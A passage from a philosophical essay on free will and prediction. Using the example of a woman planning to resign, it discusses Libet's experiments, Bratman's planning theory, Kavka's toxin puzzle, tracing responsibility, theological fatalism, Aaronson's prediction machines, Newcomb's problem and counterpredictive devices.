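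The trials come close to meeting Woodward's test for a cause, because the researchers changed people's plans from outside and those people's behaviour changed too. If Ana had decided on Sunday only that she would resign "some time soon", she might well have kept the letter past Friday.

Someone who thinks conscious intentions don't cause actions can reply that writing down a plan also changes the brain, and that the brain change alone causes the action. If this means only that every intention depends on a brain state, it is the exclusion argument again, and experiments on the timing of urges don't bear on it. But it may mean that an unconscious plan would have worked just as well. The trials can't rule this out, because none of them included a group that formed the same plans without being aware of them. Mele answers that the people who followed through were the ones who had consciously formed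 a plan, and that nobody has produced evidence that being conscious of it made no difference.

The trials also fit well with Libet's findings. Gollwitzer proposes that a specific plan ties the action to a cue, so the person acts almost automatically when the cue appears. If so, starting may need little conscious thought because the person did the thinking earlier. Ana doesn't have to decide again at her manager's desk. Even if she became aware that she was about to move her arm only a fifth of a second before it moved, she would be carrying out a decision she had been aware of since Sunday.

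### From unconscious to unfree

Of the three claims, the one about free will has the least support from these experiments. It follows from Libet's results only if a free act must begin with a conscious event that nothing unconscious prepared. Few theories of free will require that. Frankfurt asked whether people endorse the desires that move them, and Fischer and Ravizza asked whether people's way of deciding responds to reasons. A person can meet both conditions even if her brain begins to prepare a movement before she notices. Sceptics such as Pereboom and Strawson don't need the experiments, since their arguments apply even if every decision is conscious from the start.

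Libertarians have more reason to worry, because they need some choices to be open until the person makes them. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* offers them a reply to Libet: when someone is torn between options that seem equally good, the readiness potential may help cause her to decide without causing her to choose one option rather than another. Soon's experiment seems harder to answer this way, because the early activity did carry information about which button people would press. However, the predictions were right 60 per cent of the time, which leaves plenty of room for chance, and libertarians already accept that earlier events can make a choice more likely without settling it.

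A result would be more worrying if it showed that Ana's brain activity on the Monday before she decided could be used to predict, with near certainty, that she would resign, and that nothing she thought about during the rest of the week could have changed that. Her deliberation would then have made no difference. No experiment has shown anything like this. The strongest predictions concern the last second before a movement that people made for no reason, and the longest-range ones are only slightly better than guessing.

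## Is an action free if it was decided in advance?

When Ana hands in her letter on Friday, she is carrying out a decision she made on Sunday. If that decision settled the matter, she may have had nothing left to choose on Friday, and may have exercised her freedom only on Sunday. But she could have changed her mind during the week, and she didn't. Whether she acts freely on Friday depends partly on how an earlier decision affects a later action.

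### What a plan does

In the most influential account of this, Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which people make in outline and fill in as they go. During her week of thought, Ana wanted both to resign and to stay, and there was nothing wrong with that. Once she intends to resign, she has settled the question, so she doesn't have to reconsider it on Monday. On Friday, the intention will normally lead her to resign unless something makes her reopen the question.

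The intention also guides her thinking in the meantime. She has to write the letter and find out how much notice to give. If a colleague asks on Wednesday whether she will run a training course next spring, she can't consistently plan both to run it and to be gone by then. A mere desire to resign would not have these effects, because she could want to resign without ever writing a letter, and she could want to run the course as well.

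Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons why people plan ahead. They may have little time to think when they need to act, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own activities on other days. A plan serves neither purpose if the person keeps reopening it, so intentions have to resist reconsideration.

Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best, which a person has no general reason to act on if she turns out to have misjudged the situation. Bratman thinks this underrates the trouble of reconsidering. Suppose a man arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he were starting afresh, he might choose a concert instead. But switching now would mean rearranging his evening, and perhaps someone else's, so it may be reasonable for him to go to the play anyway.

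People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run. He makes an exception when thinking again would obviously be worth the trouble. The person should then do so, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement.

Ana may therefore hand in the letter on Friday partly out of a habit of not reopening settled questions. That doesn't make the action any less hers. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, point out that a habit can respond to reasons even without deliberation. Ana is like Frankfurt's driver, who lets the car coast but would turn the wheel if he needed to.

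### The gambler and the mast

In *Being and Nothingness*, Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop because he fears ruin and doesn't want to disappoint his family. The next day he approaches the gaming table and "suddenly sees all his resolutions melt away" (quoted in Sun, *The Normative Power of Resolutions*). He thought he had put up a real barrier between himself and gambling, but now he has only the memory of having felt that way. Sartre called the feeling that comes with this discovery anguish. In *The Encounter with Nothingness*, a text from the same book, he wrote that people become conscious of their freedom in anguish.

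Sartre was right that a past decision doesn't compel anyone. Sunday's decision didn't by itself prevent Ana from tearing up the letter on Thursday night. But a decision can make an action more likely without making it inevitable, and the trials of written plans suggest that this often happens.

Sun thinks the gambler also makes a mistake when he sits down to play. His resolution to stop gave him an extra reason not to gamble, much as a promise gives a person a reason to keep it, and he ignores that reason. A common objection is that people could then make any foolish action reasonable just by resolving to do it. But even if Sun is right, the gambler is still free to play, just as someone who has made a promise is still free to break it.

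Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. When he heard the song he begged them to let him go, and they tied him tighter. A resolution would have worked only if he still went along with it when the time came, but the ropes held him even though he no longer wanted them to. Staying on the ship was therefore not something he did, though he had freely given the order that kept him there.

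Some ways of binding oneself are milder. Suppose Ana signs an agreement on Sunday to give all her savings to a political party she detests if she hasn't resigned by Friday evening. She could still keep her resignation letter, though doing so would now cost her those savings. If she hands it in mainly to save her money, she acts on a reason she created for herself, and she still has a choice.

### A million dollars for an intention

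People may have less control over their intentions than over their actions. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight, a reliable brain scanner will check whether you intend to drink it the following afternoon. If it finds that you do, the billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you may change your mind once you have it.

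Forming this intention is harder than it sounds. If you plan to take the money and leave the toxin alone, you don't intend to drink it. You might decide to really drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, so drinking won't affect whether you get it. You also can't plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because then you don't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks, such as paying a hypnotist to implant the intention or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

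Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in steps, which amount to this:

1. Nothing you do tomorrow afternoon can affect whether you get the money.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a good reason not to do.
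5. So you can't intend tonight to drink the toxin.

Kavka explains this by treating an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the action. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" doesn't help, because an intention isn't a command you give yourself. Kavka concluded that intentions are "only partly volitional". Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

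People often intend to do things they think they shouldn't, so the fourth step may seem too strong. But someone who intends to smoke another cigarette at least expects to enjoy it, and nobody expects to enjoy the toxin. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that philosophers still disagree about what prevents people from forming the intention.

If Kavka is right, Ana could not have formed her intention on Sunday just to win a prize for having it. She had to see some reason to resign. This limits her will but hardly makes her less free, because an intention she could form for a fee would have little to do with what she thought worth doing.

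### Whether to drink

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argued that you can form the intention to drink the toxin because drinking it is rational. He started from a story about two farmers who would each do better if they harvested together. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has had his neighbour's help, he will gain nothing by returning it. If he therefore wouldn't return it, and his neighbour knows this, they will harvest alone and both be worse off.

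Gauthier concluded that it is a mistake to judge each action only by its consequences. He argued that a person should keep a commitment if making and keeping it leaves her better off than making no commitment. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so she should drink the toxin. He thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

Gauthier also compared deciding to drink the toxin with being forced to. Suppose that just before midnight you could have someone strap you to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If that would convince the billionaire, it would be worth a miserable night. Gauthier thought that simply deciding to drink must then be rational too, since it would earn the same money without the night on the couch. But the couch, like the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, works whether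 or not you still see any point in going through with it. If you only make a decision at midnight, you still have to drink the toxin yourself in the morning, when you have nothing left to gain.

Bratman agrees with Kavka. Once the money is in the bank, you are choosing between a painless afternoon and a sick one. Edward McClennen had objected that Bratman's own theory supports drinking, because a habit of sticking to such plans would benefit you. Bratman replied that a habit can be worth having even if it isn't worth following when doing so is obviously pointless. J. J. C. Smart had similarly criticized people who accept a rule for its good effects and then keep it when breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman accepted that the designer of a planning machine might build in McClennen's habit, since the designer cares only about how well the machine does in the long run.

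Gauthier explains well why it would pay to be someone who drinks the toxin, but that doesn't seem to be a reason to drink it. Levy likewise argues that Gauthier hasn't ruled out the possibility that it is sometimes rational to make oneself act irrationally.

Bratman later proposed a condition that separates the toxin case from ordinary temptation. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person should stick to a resolution only if she would be glad in the end that she had, and would regret it if she hadn't. A gambler who walks away from the table will probably be glad of it, but someone who drinks the toxin won't be, because he would have had the money anyway.

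### Refusing to think again

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton distinguishes reconsidering a decision (reopening the question) from revising it (changing the answer). He focuses mainly on resolutions, the intentions people form partly to overcome desires they expect to have later. For example, Ana may know on Sunday that she will be tempted on Friday to put off resigning, and resolve not to give in.

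On Holton's view, a resolution gives a person a strong reason not to reconsider when her only prompt is a desire the resolution was meant to defeat. Ana expected to feel sick with nerves on Friday morning, so if she does, she needn't think again. If her partner lost his job on Thursday, she has learned something new, and it would be stubborn not to reconsider. Holton also makes an exception for trivial resolutions. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should give up if she is desperate after one.

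Once a person reconsiders, her earlier resolution is only one consideration among many. Holton can therefore avoid saying that people create decisive reasons just by resolving to do something. He thinks that if you reconsider drinking the toxin after receiving the money, you should refuse to drink it. He is less sure whether you should reconsider. The arrival of the money is a reason to do so, but the resolution was meant to defeat exactly this wish to avoid the pain. You couldn't settle the question by deciding not to reconsider, because you would already be reconsidering. You would need a habit of not reconsidering, and toxin offers are too rare to produce one. But if food and shelter regularly went to people who intended to suffer pointlessly, parents would teach their children not to reconsider, and Holton sees nothing irrational in that.

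In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton argues that a resolution combines an intention to act with a second intention not to let temptation change one's mind about the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily.

Refusing to reconsider a decision usually takes effort, which is a reason to doubt that it means giving up one's freedom for a while. Holton compares it to squeezing a handgrip. Most people let go when it hurts, well before their muscles fail, and would hold on a little longer for a large reward. Similarly, people who break resolutions are seldom powerless, and usually give in because resisting no longer seems worth the effort. If Ana is nervous on Friday and holds firm, holding firm is something she does on Friday. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton thinks his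 account helps explain why people experience themselves as free, though he doesn't try to answer philosophers who argue that determinism would make that experience an illusion.

### "I can do no other"

Sometimes a person's past seems to leave only one option. In 1521, at an assembly in the German city of Worms, officials asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms of the Catholic Church. He asked for a day to think and then refused, allegedly saying, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Few people would deny that his refusal was free.

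Kane thinks Luther's freedom may have been derivative, meaning that it came from earlier free choices. Perhaps by then his conscience ruled out anything but refusal, but he had helped to form that conscience through self-forming actions, which were open when he performed them. On Kane's view, if no choice in Luther's life had ever been open, his refusal would not have been free. Dennett thinks Luther needed no open alternative at any time, because he was the author of his refusal and took full responsibility for it. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

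List's reading fits the way people usually talk. Someone who says "I can't lie to my sister" rarely means she is incapable of it. But suppose Luther's convictions were so strong that recanting was psychologically impossible for him. List would then have to say that Luther wasn't free, which is hard to believe of a man acting on his deepest convictions. Kane can call him free, but only if the right things happened earlier in Luther's life, which nobody at Worms could have checked. Dennett requires neither an alternative nor a special history, but he has to explain what would have been wrong if someone had secretly implanted Luther's conscience the week before.

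### The drunk driver and the jerk

Earlier choices also explain why people blame drunk drivers. Fischer and Tognazzini imagine Dan, who gets drunk at a party and drives home. His reflexes are so impaired that he can't avoid running over a pedestrian. But he could have avoided getting drunk, and he knew or should have known what might happen. Philosophers call this way of explaining responsibility "tracing" because it traces the blame back to a time when the person was in control.

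Luther acted on his own convictions, and his refusal can itself count as free. Dan, by contrast, did not freely run anyone over, but he is responsible for the accident because he freely got drunk. A person can therefore be responsible for something he was no longer free to avoid.

*Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains that theories like Fischer and Ravizza's need help with such cases because they base responsibility on the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, which a very drunk driver has lost. Others think tracing is unnecessary. According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), Matt King argues that Dan's recklessness or negligence fully explains his responsibility. Flummer defends tracing against this argument.

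Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, raised the harder problem that the earlier self often couldn't have known what would follow. His best-known example is Jeff, who at fifteen notices that rude, inconsiderate boys seem to attract girls. He trains himself to behave like them, and within a year he is a jerk. Decades later his company tells him to lay off some long-serving employees, and he does it cruelly and without a second thought. People blame Jeff, but if his character now controls what he does, the blame has to be traced back to his choice at fifteen, when he could not have foreseen laying people off. Vargas concluded that we must give up tracing, change our view of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

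Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it was enough that Jeff could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point because of the character he was acquiring, even if he didn't foresee the layoffs. Someone who chooses to get drunk doesn't know exactly what he will do later either. They also doubt that Jeff lacks control as an adult, since even a thorough jerk can usually behave better if he tries. Vargas had suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is only becoming "cool". They answer that he should still have expected to treat people badly.

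Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, argues that the problem survives their reply. But Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, thinks tracing is much less troubling once we look more closely at what people must know to be responsible.

The reply seems right about Jeff, who set out to change himself. It is less convincing about how most people acquire their characters. A girl of eight who learns to get her way by sulking can't foresee, even roughly, what sort of colleague she will be at forty. A compatibilist can often set aside her childhood and ask whether she responds to reasons as an adult. This is a bigger problem for Kane, who thinks that many adult actions are free only because of earlier choices. Some of the most important of those choices are made in childhood.

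### Sunday and Friday

Ana's case is much easier, because on Sunday she knew exactly what she was deciding to do on Friday. If she could have reconsidered during the week, and would have done so for a good reason, then she acted freely on Friday as well as on Sunday. Planning gave her more control, because without a plan, a few nervous minutes outside her manager's office might have outweighed a week of careful thought.

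Suppose instead that once she had decided on Sunday, nothing could have stopped her from resigning on Friday. Anyone who thinks freedom requires an open alternative will say that she was free on Friday only if she was free on Sunday. If the distant past settled Sunday's decision, or if it was a matter of luck, planning the resignation five days ahead doesn't make that decision any more up to her.

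A plan takes away a person's freedom if it will go ahead even when they change their mind. Suppose Ana is afraid of losing her nerve, so on Sunday she schedules an email to send her resignation on Friday morning and gives a friend the only password so that she can't cancel it. On Thursday her partner loses his job, and she wants to stay. She can't reach her friend, who is on a plane, and the email goes out. Ana is responsible for resigning because she freely scheduled the email, knowing she wouldn't be able to cancel it. But by the time her partner lost his job, which was her best reason to stay, she was no longer free to act on that reason.

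## Does an accurate prediction by someone else take away free choice?

Ana's friend was right because she knew that Ana wanted more independent work, that Ana's job was unlikely to offer it, and that Ana seldom goes back on a decision. A prediction made in this way depends on Ana's reasons, so if Ana's partner had lost his job on Thursday, the friend would have wanted to change the note.

Hume thought that everybody relies on such predictions. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that a man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon can't expect to find it there an hour later. He also wrote that a prisoner who knows his gaoler will never give way would sooner try to break through the stone and iron of his cell than try to persuade the gaoler. Hume saw no threat to freedom in such regularity, and even thought that blame requires it,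 because an action that didn't come from something lasting in a person's character would be no reason to think worse of her.

List gives a modern version. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant. He still has a choice each time, and it is no less his because they know his preferences. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, agrees that some predictability is harmless. Without it, advertisers and seducers would have nothing to exploit, and nobody would have a stable character. He once wrote a crude program that asked people to press G or H in any order they liked. By looking for patterns in their earlier presses, it regularly guessed the next key better than chance.

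The friend's prediction falls short of certainty, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) gives the example of a teacher who knows when classes will begin, although events could have proved her wrong. In the same way, the friend may have known on Monday that Ana would resign, even though the friend would have been mistaken if Ana had torn up the letter on Thursday. So an incompatibilist can accept everything Hume and List say about friends and still worry about a predictor who could not have been mistaken.

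### A prediction that could not be wrong

The usual candidate for such a predictor is God, and a 1965 paper by Nelson Pike started the modern debate. Suppose that your telephone will ring at nine tomorrow morning and that you will answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that you won't answer freely in ten steps, which amount to this:

1. Yesterday God infallibly believed that you would answer.
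2. If something happened in the past, it is now necessary that it happened, in the sense that nobody can do anything about it any more.
3. So it is now necessary that God believed yesterday that you would answer.
4. Necessarily, if God believed yesterday that you would answer, you will answer. (This is what "infallibly" means.)
5. If p is now necessary, and p entails q, then q is now necessary.
6. So it is now necessary that you will answer.
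7. If it is now necessary that you will answer, you can't do otherwise.
8. So you can't do otherwise.
9. If you can't do otherwise when you act, you don't act freely.
10. So you won't answer freely.

Philosophers generally agree that the conclusion follows from the premises. Since steps 4 and 7 only spell out definitions, an opponent has to reject step 1, 2, 5 or 9. Few have rejected step 5, which resembles the rule that Finch and Warfield used to repair the consequence argument. This argument has much the same structure as the consequence argument, with God's belief in place of the past and the laws of nature, but it doesn't depend on determinism. It would still apply even if your answering the phone had no earlier causes.

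### Which premise to give up

Some philosophers reject step 1 because they think there are no truths yet about free choices. Aristotle seems to have held this view about whether there would be a sea battle the next day. Patrick Todd defends a version on which every claim that an undetermined event *will* happen is false, because the only facts about the future are those that the present and the laws already settle. On this version, if Ana's choice was still open on Monday, her friend's note was false when it was written, although on Friday everybody would say the friend had been right. The view may not defeat the argument, because the same reasoning still applies if God had a belief about tomorrow and infallibility means that God's beliefs can't turn out false. A defender of the view has to add that God has no beliefs about undetermined choices.

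In the sixth century, Boethius rejected step 1 for a different reason. He thought God is outside time and sees all of history at once, so God didn't believe anything *yesterday*. Aquinas compared God to the centre of a circle, which is equally present to every point on the circumference. Critics object that you have no more control over what is outside time than over the past. Van Inwagen adds that a timeless God could still make a stone slab inscribed with what van Inwagen will do on a certain morning years from now. The slab would be in time, so the argument could start from the slab instead of God's belief.

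In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham rejected step 2, arguing that some facts that seem to be about the past are partly about the future. Whether Ana has just visited Paris for the last time, for example, depends on whether she ever goes back. If God's belief is a "soft" fact of this kind, it isn't fixed yet. It is hard to say which facts are soft. Marilyn Adams proposed in 1967 that a fact is soft if it entails something about the future. But the fact that Jack sat down yesterday entails that he won't sit down for the first time tomorrow, so on her test even that fact is soft. A belief that somebody held yesterday also seems as much a part of the past as an explosion last week. Fischer points out that on Ockham's view, the same state of God's mind would have been a different belief, or no belief at all, if you had let the phone ring.

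A related response is that God believed you would answer because you will answer, and not the other way round. On this view, a past fact that depends on your choice isn't fixed until you choose. Todd objects with a case in which God foresaw what you will do tomorrow and punished you for it yesterday. The punishment depends on your action just as the belief does, but few people would think you could still avoid having been punished.

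Some philosophers accept everything up to step 8 and reject step 9. David Hunt finds this answer in Augustine. God's foreknowledge resembles the idle device in Frankfurt's story, since it removes your alternatives but plays no part in why you act. Hunt argues that the fatalist's argument fails either way. Either it goes wrong before step 8, or it shows that you can't do otherwise, but for a reason that has nothing to do with why you answer the phone. In that case, your answering is a counterexample to step 9. His example also avoids the main objection to Frankfurt's, because God doesn't have to wait for a frown or any other sign. Critics reply that the two cases differ, because Frankfurt's device would have forced the agent in other circumstances and foreknowledge never forces anyone. Hunt's answer should still appeal to people who already think that freedom depends on the source of an action.

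Anyone who rejects all these answers has to give up either infallible foreknowledge or free will. Open theists give up infallible foreknowledge and believe in a God who takes risks and can be surprised.

### Is the past really necessary?

Zagzebski (2025), in *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism*, argues that the problem comes from the idea in step 2 that the past is necessary just because it is past, and isn't really about God or even freedom. The fatalist argument works for any infallible believer, so an answer that relies on God's special nature leaves most of the problem unsolved.

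People normally combine this idea with the view that the past is closed and the future is open. Suppose that some truth P about the past entails a truth F about the future. P is now necessary, so by step 5, F is now necessary too. But F is about the future, so it should be open, which is a contradiction. The contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption about knowledge or free will. If atoms could not cease to exist, the fact that an atom existed yesterday would entail that it will exist tomorrow, and the same contradiction would follow. Under determinism, it would arise for every truth about the future. Zagzebski concludes that fatalists rely on the contrast between past and future to make their premise plausible and then deny the contrast in their conclusion.

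A fatalist can reply that she needs to assume only that the past is fixed, and may then discover, perhaps to her surprise, that the future is fixed as well. But she still has to explain what kind of necessity the past has. People who say that there is no use crying over spilled milk probably mean only that nothing can be done about the spill now, not that it was necessary.

Zagzebski therefore rebuilds the argument on the idea that nothing happening now can cause or prevent a past event, but she thinks this version also fails. Nothing now can cause God to have believed yesterday that you would answer the phone. If the same held for everything that belief entails, nothing now could cause you to answer, which is absurd. So a future event can be possible to cause even if a past event that entails it is not, and she asks why preventing should be different.

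This is a good question, but it doesn't refute the fatalist. An eclipse due next year has causes at work now, though nothing we know of could prevent it. The principle about prevention could therefore be true even if the one about causes is false. But the fatalist needs a separate defence of the principle about prevention, and people's certainty about spilled milk isn't enough.

### The prediction, or what makes it possible?

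William Lane Craig found fatalism unintelligible because it implies that an action could be uncaused and still constrained, and he asked what would be constraining it. Todd answers that if God could know in advance that you would answer the phone, something must already have guaranteed that you would. On his view, that guarantee makes you unfree, and the foreknowledge is only a sign of it. Fischer and Ryan Wasserman replied in 2025 that a constraint need not be a cause. If being free means being able to add to the past as it actually was, and that past includes an infallible belief about what you will do, then you can add only one thing.

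Suppose a scientist works out, from the laws of nature and a complete description of the world, that Ana will resign. If the calculation could not have been wrong, that is because the past and the laws settled what Ana would do. They would have settled it even if the scientist had never made the calculation, so any threat to Ana's free choice comes from determinism rather than from the prediction.

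Now suppose that Ana's choice is undetermined, and that on Monday the predictor looks through a telescope that shows the future and sees her handing in her resignation letter. Such a telescope may be impossible, because it would probably require causes that work backwards in time. But if it existed, Ana's resignation would explain the prediction, and her own reasons would still explain her resignation. Someone who agrees with Fischer and Wasserman could say that she is unable to make Monday's sighting false. This inability would take away her freedom only if freedom requires an alternative that is possible given the whole actual past, and compatibilists and incompatibilists already disagree about whether it does.

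### A machine that predicts every choice

Aaronson disagrees with the idea that prediction adds nothing. He distinguishes two kinds of compatibilism:

- **Weak compatibilism:** Alice could have free will in a universe that runs entirely on mathematical laws.
- **Strong compatibilism:** Alice could have free will even if there were a physical machine that predicted all her future choices, and she could check its predictions afterwards.

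Where physics leaves something to chance, a prediction machine would only have to get the probabilities right, as physicists do for the decay of a radium atom. Aaronson accepts weak compatibilism and rejects strong compatibilism. He would be troubled by a working machine, but not by an all-knowing being that never revealed its knowledge in the physical world.

One of his reasons is that he finds it hard to see why outsiders who could predict everything Alice did would still credit her with free will instead of admitting that they understood how she worked. Another is that a perfect predictor would respond to every situation exactly as she would. No test could then distinguish it from a second copy of her, and it would be unclear which of the two was the real Alice.

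Aaronson also imagines predictions in sealed envelopes. Suppose somebody gave Ana an envelope every morning, and every night she opened it and found an exact account of what she had chosen that day. After a year without a mistake, she would probably think of herself differently. He thinks that 99 per cent accuracy would be uncanny but 51 per cent would not, and that a prediction made a minute ahead is far more threatening than one made a tenth of a second ahead.

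A compatibilist will answer that Ana still made the choices herself. She learns from the envelopes that her choices follow in a lawful way from what she is like and what happens to her, and a weak compatibilist already accepts that this is compatible with free will. The difference between the two views then depends on whether anyone could collect enough information about her brain without destroying it. Suppose two women in lawful worlds have the same thoughts and reasons, but a scanner could safely read one woman's brain and would destroy the other's. It would be strange if only the second woman had free will.

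Aaronson doesn't claim that free will is the same as unpredictability. He compares his approach to that of Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for human. Scientists could make progress on the question of how well physics would allow anyone to predict a person, and Aaronson thinks the answer would capture part of what people want to know about free will. That is a good reason to study prediction, but it doesn't show that the woman with the readable brain is unfree. The envelopes might also disturb Ana because anyone who could predict her so well could probably work out how to manipulate her, and she would be right to fear that.

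### A copy in the safe

In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) start from a similar idea, that predicting a person may require something like a copy of him, but they find it reassuring. They imagine John, a cook in a deterministic world who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment in complete detail and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which works out what he will make. The next morning, John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup.

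Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely depends on how the computer gets its answer, not on whether it finishes before breakfast or long after. If its method is unrelated to John's thoughts, he has reason to worry that they made no difference. But perhaps any successful method has to reproduce his memory of his wife and the feelings that came with it. Then those thoughts are the source of the omelette, even inside the safe. If John is the pattern of his thoughts and feelings rather than the matter in his apartment, the computer has run another copy of him. Krumm and Müller call this "computational sourcehood".

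They state the idea in terms of Turing machines, which are idealised computers. A universal Turing machine U can do the work of any other machine T if it receives a description of T. If x is the input and p_T is the description, then

U(p_T, x) = T(x).

Here T stands for John, x for the state of John and his apartment the night before, and U for the computer in the safe. The equation means only that U gives the same output as T. Krumm and Müller conjecture that for most machines T, U can produce that output only by simulating T step by step in some form.

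Textbook universal machines work this way, but nobody has proved that all of them must. The main obstacle is defining "simulating". One possible definition is that U simulates T if some rule lets us recover each state of T from the states of U. If the rule can be complicated, it can do all the computing itself, and then even a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 would qualify as simulating John. If the rule has to be simple, the definition excludes some real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates T faithfully but encrypts most of its working, so no simple rule could recover the states of T. They suggest looking for rules that preserve structure, so that similar states of T correspond to similar states of U, but they haven't found a precise definition of "similar".

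Even if the conjecture were proved, a larger objection would remain. The conjecture is about most computations, whether or not they involve an agent. If a computer could predict a storm only by simulating it, the storm would be the source of its rain in the same sense. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would also be the source of his drug-taking, since a simulation of him would have to include his craving. Computational sourcehood might therefore show that a person's thoughts help cause his actions, but not that he is free. Krumm and Müller claim only that it could help to justify regarding John as the source of his actions.

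Their question about how a prediction is made is still useful for less perfect predictors. Ana's friend doesn't need a copy of her, but does think about her reasons, so the prediction includes a rough version of them. By contrast, if a blood test taken years earlier could show without fail who would resign and on which day, whatever they learned in the meantime, Ana would have much better reason to think her week of deliberation was pointless.

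### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, in which the chooser's reward depends on a prediction. Ana sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and knows that he is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

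| Ana's choice | He predicted the opaque box alone | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to treat her choice as evidence of what he predicted. The expected values are then:

- Opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So she should take one box, and the predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If he is right with probability p, one box has the higher expected value whenever

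1,000,000p > 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p),

which means whenever p is more than 0.5005. At 60 per cent, the accuracy of the program that predicted button presses from brain scans, the figures would be $600,000 and $401,000.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing Ana does now can change that. If the opaque box contains x dollars, she gets x by taking it alone and x + 1,000 by taking both. Taking both is better in each column of the table, so it is the dominant choice. Let q be the probability, before she chooses, that the million is there. If her choice can't affect q, she can expect 1,000,000q from one box and 1,000,000q + 1,000 from two, however accurate the predictor is.

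*Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) traces the disagreement to two ideas of free choice. Two-boxers assume that a free choice is independent of everything in the past. If Ana takes one box and finds the million, they think she could have taken both, and the prediction would then have been wrong. One-boxers agree that she could have taken both, but assume the predictor would then have foreseen it and left the box empty. Neither side has to believe that she changes the past. Fourny thinks both choices are rational, given the assumptions behind them.

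This resembles the split among compatibilists over what would have been different if Ana had stayed in her job. On Lewis's view, the million would still have been in the box, and taking both boxes would have earned her another $1,000. Compatibilists who keep the laws the same can say that the prediction might have been different too. But Fourny's diagnosis doesn't fit everyone. A one-boxer may rely only on the probabilities, without any claim about what would have happened, and a two-boxer may be a determinist who thinks only that choices don't cause earlier events.

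Aaronson would take one box. He argues that Ana could base her choice on anything, even on whether a childhood friend's name has an odd number of letters, so a reliable predictor would have to simulate her in such detail that the simulation amounted to another Ana. As she deliberates, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her choice affects what goes into the box, with the cause before the effect, as usual. The argument is ingenious, but it works only for a nearly perfect predictor. A predictor who was right 60 per cent of the time might need only a questionnaire, and the expected values would still favour one box.

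Deliberation can lead to a choice that somebody has foreseen, and the predictor might have succeeded by foreseeing how Ana would reason. Some people dismiss the puzzle because they think that if such a predictor existed, Ana would have no free will and deliberating would be pointless. But she would still face the problem if she gave up deliberating, since she would still leave with one box or two.

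## Can a correct prediction be told to the person it is about?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem hides his forecast in a box, and Aaronson's envelopes stay sealed until night. But suppose Ana's friend had shown her the note on Monday. Ana might have laughed and resigned on Friday as planned. Or she might have hated being so predictable and decided to stay, and then the note would have been wrong because she had read it.

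A clever friend could try to predict Ana's reaction and write a different note to allow for it. That doesn't always work, and a very simple machine shows why.

### A box with two lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone tells the box which light it will show, it shows the other. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device, and almost anyone could build one. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, writes one as a program of a few lines that asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", then chooses the other.

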